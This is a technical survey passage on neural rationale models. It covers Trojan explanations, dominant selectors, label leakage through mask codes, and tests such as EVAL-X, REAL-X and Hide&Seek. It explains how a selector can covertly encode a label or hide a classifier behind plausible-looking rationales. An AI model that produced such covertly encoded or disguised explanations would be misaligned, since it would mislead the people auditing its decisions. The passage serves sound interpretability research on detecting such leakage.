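The guarantee also doesn't imply that every kept word affected the prediction. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) considers a model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a positive review. If the rationale contains "bottle" along with real praise, a reader will assume that the praise led to the label. A length penalty discourages superfluous words but doesn't exclude them. Camburu leaves open whether one can check for them without running the model on every subset of the rationale, which would take about a thousand runs for ten words.

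The first premise also depends on how the model is coded. As Jain and colleagues point out, in BERT or a bidirectional recurrent network, the vector for one word may contain information from any other word in the text. A selector built on such a network computes a vector for every word, and a programmer might save time by passing the vectors of the kept words straight to the predictor. The vector for "color" could then contain information from the drinker's complaint about the foam, even though the complaint is not in the rationale. The guarantee holds only if the predictor encodes the kept words from scratch, as it does in FRESH. The selector and predictor could share weights, provided the network runs a second time on the kept words alone.

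### Trojan explanations

The literature accepts a rationale as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a rationale can meet this standard and still be useless to the person who reads it. They consider three uses:

- In a *dispute*, someone objects that the model ignored an important word, or that the words it kept support a different outcome.
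- To *debug* a model, a developer checks whether it picked the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, since the two errors need different repairs.
- For *advice*, someone who doesn't know the right answer uses the rationale to learn which part of the text matters, or to decide how far to trust the model.

In each case the person assumes that the kept words matter because of what they mean. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term *Trojan explanation* for a rationale that carries information in some other way that its reader wouldn't expect. They describe three forms. The mask alone may reveal the label, for instance if the selector keeps words from the beginning of the text for one class and from the end for the other. The kept words may map to labels by an arbitrary rule, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or a certain number of capital letters.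 Or one class may be the default, so that the selector keeps words that indicate the class only for the other classes, and the predictor infers the default when such words are absent.

Such a rationale looks random, so a user seeking advice from the model may distrust a reasonable decision. Someone disputing a decision may object to what the kept words mean, but that objection is irrelevant if the predictor only counted commas. A developer who sees a rationale without any telling words will probably conclude that the selector picked the wrong part of the text, when the predictor was using the absence of those words as its signal.

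Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real masks contain this kind of information. They trained a recurrent network to predict a rationale model's decision from the mask alone, with none of the text. The table shows how often it was right. Gaps mark cases where training didn't converge.

| Dataset | Random guessing | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
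| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |
| AGNews (4 topics) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Evidence Inference (3 outcomes) | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (20 topics) | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |

The 2016 model's masks on IMDB revealed the most about the label. FRESH's masks revealed less on IMDB, but they still predicted the label better than guessing on every dataset, so training the parts separately doesn't remove the signal. FRESH keeps a fixed share of each text, so the proportion of kept words can't encode the label, but their positions can.

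Jacovi and Goldberg write that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores this signal, but that the result doesn't prove the predictor uses it. The signal can also have harmless causes. A mask has one entry per word, so it reveals the length of the text, and positive reviews may be longer than negative ones or put the verdict in a different place. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because a network that always predicts the model's most frequent decision can beat it without learning anything from the mask.

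A second test, by Jacovi and Goldberg, has a better control. They counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in each rationale and predicted the model's decision from the counts, then did the same with the full text as the control. For the 2016 model on IMDB, the full-text counts gave 51.2% and the rationale counts gave 57.8%. The rationale counts were more informative for every model and dataset they report, so the selection had concentrated this information. The effect is small for FRESH, though, at one to four percentage points.

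### The dominant selector

A rationale can mislead even if the predictor uses the words in it according to their ordinary meaning. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a model wrongly labels the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative and displays the word "disappointed". "Iran" is the stronger sign of a negative review in the training data, because "disappointed" also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". But the selector has learned to imitate rationales marked by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore bases its decision on "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. If the review said "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the label would be positive.

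This works because the predictor learns what a word implies only from reviews where the selector keeps it. Suppose that 60% of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but 90% of those that also mention Iran are. If the selector keeps "disappointed" only when "Iran" is present, then 90% of the predictor's inputs containing "disappointed" come from negative reviews. The predictor therefore learns to treat the word as strong evidence of a negative review, which is correct for the inputs it receives.

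Jacovi and Goldberg call this failure the *dominant selector*, and it interferes most with debugging. A developer who sees "disappointed" will assume that the model overreacted to one word and may add training examples with "not disappointed", which would leave the bias against films about Iran in place.

Their other example shows how this affects disputes about a model's decision. A long review of a plastic book holder calls it nice, strong and sturdy, but also a little too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. Two imaginary models label the review positive, one after selecting only the word "nice" and the other after selecting passages that summarise the review. If a user claims that sturdiness played no part in the first model's decision, nobody can verify this, because the selector may have used the whole review and then picked a word certain to produce a positive label. The same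 claim appears easier to check with the second model, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that its selector works any differently.

Making rationales more convincing wouldn't solve the problem. The selector in the Iran example went wrong because it imitated human rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because the user wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded of it.

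### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people can understand a rationale either as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything the decision used, or as evidence picked afterwards to support the decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. It officially selects the rationale before making the decision, so the rationale isn't evidence picked to support one. The rationale isn't a neutral summary either if the selector has already predicted a label, because the order is then predict, select, predict. A selector with no access to the task could count as a real summariser, but Jacovi and Goldberg know of no current model that has one.

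Their alternative, *predict-select-verify*, puts the prediction first. The predictor labels the full text, $\hat{y} = f(x)$. The selector then chooses a mask $z$, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same label from the kept words alone:

$$f(z \odot x) = \hat{y}.$$

When the decision already exists, the selector can't cause it, and accuracy is that of a classifier that reads the full text. The user learns that the selected words would have been enough for this predictor to reach this label.

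The label now comes from the complete text, so the dropped words may have contributed to it, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the rationale covers everything the predictor used. This makes the method close to post-hoc explanation with an added check. The check is not very demanding, because the predictor outputs some label for any snippet. With two classes, a meaningless snippet could easily pass by luck. A trivial one could pass too, and Jacovi and Goldberg concede that even with this method, "nice" would be of little use as evidence for the book holder.

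To find more useful rationales, they ask why the model chose one label *rather than* another. In one example, a news item about a software flaw in Siemens phones belongs under Business, but the model labelled it Sci/Tech. Given only the body of the article, the model chose the correct label. Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed the label back to Sci/Tech. This helps a developer by locating the error in the headline.

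Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) object in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that this procedure runs the predictor on texts with missing words, which differ from its training data and can produce arbitrary labels. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce the problem by also training their predictor on randomly masked texts. But a selector picks words systematically, so random masks don't fully prepare the predictor. The problem is smaller in a select-then-predict model, because the predictor trains on the selector's own rationales.

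### Does the selector need an explanation too?

Zheng and colleagues prefer models that select before they predict, but they argue that nobody can accept a rationale as an explanation without understanding how the selector chose it. In their example, an ordinary, opaque classifier labels reviews from the full text. A selector then keeps the first word of the review if the classifier's answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a predictor learns to recover the answer from these one or two words. The combined model is as accurate as the opaque classifier and satisfies both premises of the faithfulness argument, but its rationales do not explain its answers.

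Anyone would notice rationales like that, so Zheng and colleagues disguise them. The selector keeps the three most positive words if the classifier's answer is positive and the three most negative words if it is negative. They then propose training a single network to reproduce these selections, which hides the classifier inside what looks like a normal selector. The rationales would seem sensible to a person, but the decision would still come from the hidden classifier. Requiring the rationale to contain all the relevant words wouldn't expose the hidden classifier, because the selector could include those words along with the one-or-two-word cue, and the extra text would make the cue harder to spot.

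They also compare a rationale to the last internal vector of an image classifier. Like a rationale, the vector condenses the input, and similar images get similar vectors, but hardly anyone presents it as an explanation, because an opaque network produced it. The comparison is only partly fair, because every pixel may have contributed to the vector, whereas a rationale omits the content of dropped words.

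The construction shows that such a model is possible but does not show that training tends to produce one. Zheng and colleagues tested real selectors by training the 2016 model and HardKuma on the five-class film-review sentences, where each kept a little under a quarter of the words. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters checked 100 replacements, found the sentiment unchanged in 91, and judged the original rationale still adequate in all 91. The researchers counted only replacements that left the model's label unchanged, so a stable selector should have kept the same words.

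The rationale changed after 33.5% of the replacements for HardKuma and 22.6% for the 2016 model. In the 2016 model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word, which makes some sense, but in HardKuma only 29.6% were. The rest affected other words, often five or more positions away. Most changes were small, however, usually involving a single word. And since any non-zero HardKuma entry counts as selected, even a shift from zero to a tiny value counts as a change. The results show that these selectors are erratic in their details, but not that they make hidden decisions.

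In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's rationales before and after a replacement. They then tried to pick the real pair of rationales from two candidates. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40. Some participants cited grammar or unusual words as their reasons, and others admitted to "lots of guessing". So few answers can't rule out a modest skill, but they give no sign that people can predict a selector's rationales from examples.

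### A test bed for post-hoc explanations

Camburu and colleagues wanted to use the guarantee to test other explanation methods. Researchers usually don't know which words a neural network relied on, so they can't tell whether a post-hoc explanation is right. With a select-then-predict model, they can count an explanation as wrong if it ranks a dropped word first, but only if the model has no handshakes.

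Their solution is to run the model a second time, on its own rationale. Write $S(x)$ for the words that the selector keeps from text $x$. Camburu and colleagues retain a review only if

$$S(S(x)) = S(x),$$

that is, if the selector keeps every word when the rationale is all it gets. The predictor then receives the same input both times and outputs the same score, so deleting all the dropped words at once has no effect on the result. The "very good" example fails this check. Given only "very", the selector keeps nothing and the score changes from 1 to 0.5.

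They applied this check, the simplest one on the dropped words, to the 2016 model on beer reviews. It removed 15.9% of the reviews for appearance, 39.2% for palate and 72.0% for smell. These are only potential handshakes, because the selector may have dropped something as minor as an "a" at the edge of a phrase the second time, with hardly any effect on the score.

Of the remaining reviews, they used only those with at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a kept word whose removal changes the predictor's output by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That left about 44,600 reviews across the three aspects. They tested three post-hoc methods on these reviews, LIME, SHAP and L2X. SHAP credits each word with its average effect across many combinations of the other words, and L2X trains a network to pick a fixed number of words that best predict the model's output. The table shows how often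 each method ranked a dropped word as the most important word in the review.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| SHAP | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| L2X | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |

Less severe errors were common, with L2X ranking at least one dropped word above a clearly relevant one in roughly 30% of the reviews for each aspect. In one palate review, the selector kept only "gorgeous", while L2X gave top ranks to "mouthfeel" and "lacing". A person judging by common sense might well have preferred L2X's explanation, because the palate aspect is about mouthfeel.

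The significance of these error rates depends on assumptions that Camburu later set out in her thesis. One is that the dropped words in the retained reviews are irrelevant. The 2019 paper presents this as proven, but the check only shows that deleting all of them *together* changes nothing, and their effects may cancel out. She gives the example of a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" and an imaginary model that adds up the three opinions. Deleting the opinions on smell and taste leaves the score at 1, but deleting only the praise for the smell lowers it to 0.4. In the thesis, she therefore claims only that the kept words are sufficient, and assumes the rest are irrelevant.

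The test also assumes that removing a single word reveals whether that word was relevant, although the removal can itself distort the prediction. It further assumes that an explanation should name the words that were enough for this particular prediction. LIME and SHAP instead average over many altered versions of the text, so some of their "errors" may be correct answers to a different question. Camburu therefore presents the test as a sanity check, not a full evaluation.

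### Exclusion as a checkable property

Researchers who build these models have kept the guarantee as their main selling point. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) names it *certification of exclusion* and defines it to mean that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) repeat the definition almost word for word. The 2023 paper also mentions the call by Zheng and colleagues for more rigorous evaluation, but keeps the definition. The definition is correct for the predictor, but taken literally it is too strong, because a dropped word can contribute to the prediction through the mask.

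Most explanations don't guarantee even this restricted form of exclusion. The 2021 paper contrasts it with attention, where a word with a low weight can still have a large influence on the prediction. A hard mask allows a much stricter test: if the mask is held fixed and every dropped word is replaced with a random one, the predictor's output must be identical. This test requires no human judgment about which words ought to matter, and it would expose a predictor that receives contextual vectors by mistake.

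Testing the complete model means running the selector again too, and the architecture doesn't guarantee the outcome of that test. Jain and colleagues cite sensitive features such as gender as a reason for wanting faithful explanations. Suppose a model assesses loan applications and its rationale leaves out the applicant's gender. The predictor didn't receive that word, but the selector might have kept different words for an applicant of another gender. Checking this requires changing the word and running the whole model again.

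## Can the choice of tokens carry the label?

The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the label before choosing which words to keep. The predictor receives the kept words, which also reveal the selector's choice. If the two networks learn a shared code during training, that choice alone can convey the label.

The mask has far more room than such a code needs. There are

$$\binom{100}{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

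ways to keep 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 100, and picking one of them conveys $\log_2(1.7 \times 10^{13})$, or about 44 bits. A positive-or-negative label takes one bit and a five-star rating about 2.3. Shorter rationales don't solve this, because a selector that keeps a single token still has 100 options, which is 6.6 bits. Nor does insisting on one unbroken phrase. A run of ten consecutive tokens can start in 91 places, which is 6.5 bits.

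These figures are upper limits, and they don't show that any trained model uses a code. Jacovi and Goldberg found that real masks predict the label somewhat better than guessing, but this doesn't show whether the predictor uses that information.

### Deleting words instead of blanking them

If zeros or padding replace the dropped words, the positions of the kept words can encode the label. FRESH prevents this by deleting the dropped words, so the predictor doesn't receive the original positions.

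The predictor still receives words that the selector chose, and that choice can carry the label. Nearly every long English review contains both "the" and "and", so their presence doesn't indicate whether the review is positive. But a selector could keep "the" whenever the review is positive and "and" whenever it is negative. The predictor would learn this pattern during training and predict every label correctly.

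The number of words the selector keeps can also convey the label, for instance one word for a positive review and none for a negative one. Fixing the length of the rationale prevents this, but the selector can still encode the label by keeping "the" for one class and "and" for the other.

### Why joint training rewards a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the joint objective favours codes like these. Their input is any list of $D$ features, such as pixels, lab values or tokens. Each dropped feature becomes a marker that no real feature can equal. The two networks train together to maximise the log-probability of the correct label minus a penalty that grows with the number of kept features. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022) show in *Explainability as statistical inference* that the 2016 rationale model fits the same scheme, with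 its continuity penalty as an extra term.

By Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues, if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature. With $D$ features, there are $D$ masks that keep one feature and one that keeps none, so each class can have its own mask. The selector determines the class from the full input and outputs that class's mask, and the predictor recovers the class from the mask alone, whatever the kept feature contains. The predictions are perfect, and keeping more features would only increase the penalty.

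On the beer reviews, selecting a six-word phrase in the middle of the text added 0.003 to the 2016 objective. Selecting a single word in the same place would add 0.0015. If that word's position encoded the rating, the model would predict at least as well with half the penalty.

Real labels are rarely certain, and a code can convey that uncertainty. In a more general version of the lemma, each mask stands for a set of class probabilities instead of a class. A text of 100 tokens has 101 masks that keep at most one token, one for each whole-percentage probability of a positive label from 0 to 100. If a mask can keep up to two tokens, there are 5,051 masks.

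Lemma 2 is about features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. Heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of death if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if troponin is normal. An explanation of the predicted risk should include troponin in both cases, but joint training favours leaving it out.

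The proof treats the true rule as a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. One selector keeps the features in the relevant set and those that led to it, such as troponin. Another keeps only the set. Since no two branches end in the same set, the set alone identifies the branch, and the predictor does equally well with either selector. The second selector scores better because it keeps fewer features.

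Both lemmas describe the optimum of the objective, which training may never reach. Lemma 1 also assumes that the predictor can tell all the masks apart, which it can't do when unselected tokens are deleted. With two classes, though, the selector can still encode the label by selecting either one word or none, which stays within the lemma's limit of one feature.

### How to evaluate a selection without learning its code

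Jethani and colleagues tested two existing methods, L2X and INVASE. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X in *Learning to Explain*. It is one of the post-hoc methods that Camburu and colleagues later tested on beer reviews. Its selector trains jointly with a new predictor, which learns to reproduce the original classifier's output from a fixed number of kept features, with the rest set to zero. In INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), the number of kept features can vary between inputs, and a third network provides a baseline that steadies the selector's training.

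L2X is supposed to find the features that share the most information with the classifier's output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that this interpretation holds only if the predictor outputs the true probability of the label given the kept features. Joint training doesn't push the predictor toward that probability, because the predictor gets a lower loss by also using the fact that the selector picked those features.

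The accuracy of the joint model can't be used to detect a code, since the code contributes to that accuracy. Retraining a new predictor on the selected features doesn't help, because the new predictor can learn the code from the same examples. This also applies to the final predictor in FRESH, although nothing in FRESH rewards the selector for producing a code. A classifier trained on full inputs hasn't learned a code, but its output for an input full of blanks may be arbitrary, which is the problem Zheng and colleagues raised about predict-select-verify.

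EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains on masks that have no connection to the input. For each training example the program flips a fair coin for every feature, drops the feature on tails, and trains the evaluator to predict the label from the rest:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)} \big[\log q_\eta(y \mid m(x, r))\big].$$

Here $r$ is the random mask, $m(x, r)$ is the input with the marker in place of the dropped features, and $q_\eta$ is the evaluator. The coin flips are independent of the label, so the pattern of dropped features doesn't help predict it. For every possible subset of features, the optimal evaluator outputs the probability of the label given the values that remain.

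A single network may struggle to do this for every subset, so Jethani and colleagues checked it on small artificial datasets with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. They compared the results using AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). EVAL-X gave scores up to 0.027 too low, but the same selection method scored best under both evaluations.

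REAL-X uses the same idea to train the model itself. It trains the predictor only on randomly masked inputs, and trains the selector to find a small set of features from which that predictor gets the right label. If the selector started to encode the label in its choice of features, the predictor would not learn the code, so the code would not improve the predictions.

### Results on images, tables and X-rays

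Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They trained every method with several limits or penalties on the number of pixels selected, then chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within five points of the 97.8% scored by a network given the full image. To separate the effect of random masks from that of the training algorithm, they added BASE-X, which trains its selector as REAL-X does but trains the predictor jointly with it.

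| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Nobody can recognise a digit from one pixel, and EVAL-X does barely better than the 10% or so expected from guessing. L2X's selector had itself classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, much as Lemma 1 describes. BASE-X kept few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7.

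REAL-X also loses seven points under EVAL-X, even though its predictor and the evaluator were trained the same way. Presumably the selector learned to exploit mistakes peculiar to its own predictor. Random masks don't prevent this, because they only stop the predictor from adapting to the selector.

The artificial data test Lemma 2. The sign of an eleventh feature determines which of two formulas produces the label, and neither formula uses that feature. Each range in the table covers three datasets with different pairs of formulas.

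| Method | How often it kept the deciding feature | Share of kept features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3–61.5% | 19.0–22.0% |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2% | 1.1–3.1% |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0% | 1.1–1.6% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 2.6–10.7% |

At the optimum in Lemma 2, the joint methods would never keep the deciding feature. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rate of keeping it to incomplete training, and L2X's to its fixed number of features, which can leave room for an extra one. REAL-X always kept the deciding feature, but it also kept more irrelevant features than INVASE did.

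In the last experiment, the models distinguished chest X-rays of enlarged hearts from a roughly equal number of normal ones. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% under EVAL-X, while BASE-X scored 74.3% and 51.7%. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis, without being told which method had made each selection. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The rankings measure how plausible the selections are, so they support the EVAL-X scores but don't prove that the selections are faithful.

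These experiments show that joint training can produce codes, and on MNIST it produced an almost complete one. But they all use images or tables, so they don't show how often this happens with text.

### The price of random masks

The predictor in REAL-X has to predict well from any subset of the features, while a jointly trained predictor only has to handle the subsets its selector picks. There are 2,048 subsets of 11 features and about $10^{30}$ subsets of 100 tokens.

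The coin flips also train the predictor on rationales of the wrong length. A random mask over 100 tokens keeps about 50 of them, give or take 5. The chance that it keeps 10 or fewer is less than one in $10^{16}$, so the predictor would never train on a rationale as short as the ones it has to handle later. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, suggest that this mismatch is why REAL-X predicted worse than its rivals in their experiments, especially with short selections. An obvious remedy is to pick the number of tokens to keep at random before choosing which ones. EVAL-X's argument would still hold, because it only requires that the mask be independent of the input and that every subset have some chance of appearing.

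Senetaire and colleagues identify another difficulty, caused by replacing dropped values with a constant. If 0 stands for "dropped", the best prediction for a value of exactly 0 may differ sharply from the best prediction for 0.001, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the normal range of the data, although they used 0 in their own experiments. When Senetaire and colleagues varied the constant on one of the artificial datasets, values outside the range from −1 to 1 made both selection and accuracy much worse. This should be less of a problem for text, because a special token for "dropped" can't be confused with a word.

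### Random values in place of blanks

Senetaire and colleagues train the selector and predictor jointly, but they replace dropped features with random draws instead of a constant. If every feature has a believable value, the predictor can't easily detect which ones the selector dropped.

In one test, each image showed an MNIST digit next to a picture of clothing, in random order, and the digit was the label. A selector that keeps pixels from the clothing is either using them to encode the label or wasting them. With about 10% of the pixels kept, random draws led the selector to keep fewer clothing pixels than either a constant or REAL-X's method did. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, however, random draws and constants performed about equally well.

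Ellinson and colleagues (2026) take up the same idea and prove a more general result about the harm blanks can do. They study what they call *switch features*, which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. For a café, temperature might be a switch feature if profits depend on iced drink sales above 20 °C and on hot chocolate sales below it.

An honest selector keeps the temperature every day. Now suppose the selector drops it on warm days, and the predictor treats a missing temperature as "warm". The predictions stay exactly the same, because only the range mattered, and the selector keeps one feature fewer on every warm day. If $\lambda$ is the penalty per feature, the total loss changes to

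$$\ell_{\text{code}} = \ell_{\text{honest}} - \lambda\, P(\text{warm}).$$

So if 70% of days are warm, some solution beats the honest one and omits the temperature 70% of the time. In general, such a solution can have an omission rate at least as high as the probability of the most common range. This result doesn't require the branches to use different features, as Lemma 2 does, or limit the number of classes, as Lemma 1 does.

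Ellinson and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on the "achievable" rate of misidentification. A trained model's rate can be lower, since training may miss the code, or higher, since other codes may omit the feature even more often. In the artificial data described above, the deciding feature is positive half the time, so the figure is 50%. INVASE kept the feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to what the construction would give. But when Ellinson and colleagues made the features correlated, INVASE's rate ranged from 6% to 84% across settings.

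Their model, Hide&Seek, mixes each feature with a random replacement:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\, \hat{x}_j, \qquad 0 \le m_j \le 1.$$

The selector outputs the weights $m_j$, and $\hat{x}_j$ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen training example. The mask is soft, so ordinary backpropagation can train both networks together. The penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the model can learn to predict before the penalty pushes the weights down.

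Hide&Seek kept the deciding feature in a median of 100% of cases on all three datasets. It found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, compared with 83% to 90% for INVASE. When Ellinson and colleagues manually added the deciding feature wherever INVASE had omitted it, INVASE's figure rose above 99%, so those omissions explain the entire gap. A Hide&Seek run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE, though Hide&Seek's networks were far smaller.

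### Does this make leakage impossible?

Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage is theoretically impossible in an idealised version of Hide&Seek that uses a hard mask and draws replacements from the *conditional* distribution, the distribution of the dropped features given the kept ones. They argue that the mixed input then has the same distribution as real inputs, so the predictor can't distinguish replaced values from original ones.

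The actual model draws each replacement from the feature's *marginal* distribution, which ignores the other features, so a replacement can stand out when two features usually move together. The soft mask can also reveal which features were partly dropped, because it lowers their variance. If a feature has variance 1, averaging it with an independent replacement gives a variance of 0.5, so half-dropped features cluster closer to the mean.

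Ellinson and colleagues reply that a predictor would have to learn how all the features relate before it could spot a replacement. Their results support this, since Hide&Seek kept the deciding feature in 99.4% of cases even with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of features. But this tests for only one code, and a model could keep that feature and still use a different code. Ellinson and colleagues also tried a closer approximation to conditional draws, which performed slightly worse.

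The idealised version also has a gap, because its proof treats the set of kept features as fixed in advance. The selector actually chooses the set based on the input, so the choice itself can carry information about the label. Suppose an input contains 100 fair coin flips unrelated to the label, and the label depends on 30 other features in such a complicated way that a selector would have to keep all 30 to convey the label through them. A selector can instead keep ten heads if the label is positive and ten tails if it is negative, with random draws replacing everything else.

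The predictor now receives either ten heads or ten tails, plus 90 fresh flips. If it predicts "positive" whenever heads outnumber tails, it will be right about 85% of the time, without any information from the 30 features that matter. The flips are independent of one another and of everything else, so the marginal draws here are the same as conditional draws. For some values of the length penalty, this code also has a lower loss than keeping all 30 features. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that the selected set depends on the input when they discuss their alternative sampling method, but they don't apply the point to their own guarantee.

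Random draws do mean that a code needs more kept coins. With a fixed blank, one kept coin would convey the label with certainty, whereas here ten kept coins convey it with a 15% error rate.

### What text would require

None of this transfers directly to rationales. A marginal draw for a word is a random word from the corpus, which is easy to spot in a phrase like "a very pleasant parking red-amber color". A conditional draw would require a language model that fills the gaps using only the kept words. With 10 words kept out of 100, it would have to generate the other 90, and some of those might be "awful" or "superb". The predictor would therefore need to average its output over many fillings, or the label would depend on words that the reviewer never wrote. Soft masks would also be a problem, since a vector halfway between "ruby" and "parking" doesn't correspond to any word. A hard mask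 solves this but brings back the difficult gradients that Hide&Seek's design avoids.

REAL-X looks easier to adapt. It needs a special token for dropped words and a predictor trained on random masks of every length, including very short ones. EVAL-X, built the same way, could check an existing rationale model without changing it.

An early result from L2X suggests that networks can classify such sparse text. Chen and colleagues selected ten words from each IMDB film review (231 words on average) and gave them to the original classifier, with padding in place of the rest. Although the classifier had trained only on full reviews, its prediction matched the one it made from the full text in over 90% of cases. People who read only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, excluding reviews they judged neutral. Neither the classifier nor the people had trained with the selector,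 so the words can't have been an arbitrary code like "the" and "and".

The selected tokens could still have been a biased sample, like the three most positive words chosen by Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector. Given such words, the original classifier, a human reader and EVAL-X would all classify the review as positive, even if it was mixed.

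## How can label leakage be defined and measured?

Each test described so far detects a particular kind of code. A network that predicts the label from the mask alone can find codes in the positions of the kept words, and artificial data can show whether a selector omits one known deciding feature. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a definition that covers any code. A selection leaks, and is called *encoding*, if learning that the selector chose the words in the rationale changes the probability of the label for someone who already knows what those words are.

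Their smallest example has three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each set by a fair coin flip. The label copies $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, with 90% reliability in both cases. The selector reads $c$ and then shows the user whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label copies, but never $c$ itself.

Suppose the selector shows $a = 1$. Someone who knows only that $a$ is 1 must average over both values of $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. If $c$ is 0, the label copies $b$, so $a$ is irrelevant and the probability is 0.5. The average is 0.7. But someone who also knows that the selector chose $a$ can infer that $c$ is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

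A test on the mask alone would detect no problem here, because the mask reveals only $c$, which on its own is independent of the label. The selector also meets Yu and colleagues' conditions for a good rationale. The chosen bit and its position predict the label as well as all three bits do (sufficiency), the two hidden bits together carry no information about the label (comprehensiveness), and a single bit is as compact as possible. Yet the user never learns that $c$ determined which bit mattered.

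### The formal definition

Write $v$ for a set of positions in the text, $x_v$ for the words at those positions, and $w$ for the particular words found there. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector keeps exactly the positions in $v$, and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, with more than zero probability, it produces a selection for which

$$p(y \mid x_v = w,\; E_v = 1) \;\neq\; p(y \mid x_v = w).$$

In other words, the label and the selector's choice are still dependent given the kept words. Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the kept words don't already determine that the selector would choose them and the choice adds information about the label.

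Two honest selectors for the three bits show why both are necessary. One shows $c$ and the bit that $c$ points to. Its choice adds no information, because $c$ already determines which other bit is shown. The other selector shows $a$ or $b$ based on a coin flip. Nobody can predict that choice from the bit shown, but it has no connection to the label.

A selection that doesn't encode has what Puli and colleagues call a "what you see is what you get" property: any word that influenced the selection and helps predict the label is either in the rationale or adds no information about the label beyond it. This partly answers Zheng and colleagues' complaint that users don't know how the selector made its choice. Users still wouldn't know, but the choice couldn't contain hidden evidence about the label.

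The definition is so strict, though, that almost any selector that compares different parts of a text will probably leak a little. Suppose a selector keeps the strongest opinion about a beer's look, and in one review it keeps a phrase about the pleasant color. A reader who knows how the selector works can infer that the review contains no stronger complaint about the foam, which makes a high rating slightly more likely. Measuring how much a selector leaks is therefore more informative than establishing whether it leaks.

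### Three kinds of encoding

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers the three kinds of code that earlier papers had described informally.

In *position-based* encoding, the location of the kept words reveals the label, and the words themselves are uninformative. For example, a selector might keep the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. If the rationale is an opening "The", its position shows that the review was labeled positive, even though the word is not evidence of sentiment.

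In *prediction-based* encoding, the selector predicts the label from the whole text and then keeps the word that most strongly indicates that label, even if the word is about something else. Puli and colleagues imagine reviews that follow one of two patterns: "My day was terrible, but the movie was …", ending in "good" or "not great", and "The movie was …, but the day was not great", with "not great" or "terrible" in the gap. When the day was terrible and the movie not great, the selector shows "terrible", since that word is usually the clearer sign of a bad review. If all four reviews are equally common, two thirds of those with "terrible" as the fourth word are negative, but all of those where the selector shows that word are negative.

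In *marginal* encoding, one part of the input determines which other part matters, and the selector leaves the deciding part out. The three-bit example, the troponin test and the café's temperature all have this structure. A text version might read "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The second sentence determines which adjective describes the movie, so a selector that shows only that adjective leaks what the second sentence contained.

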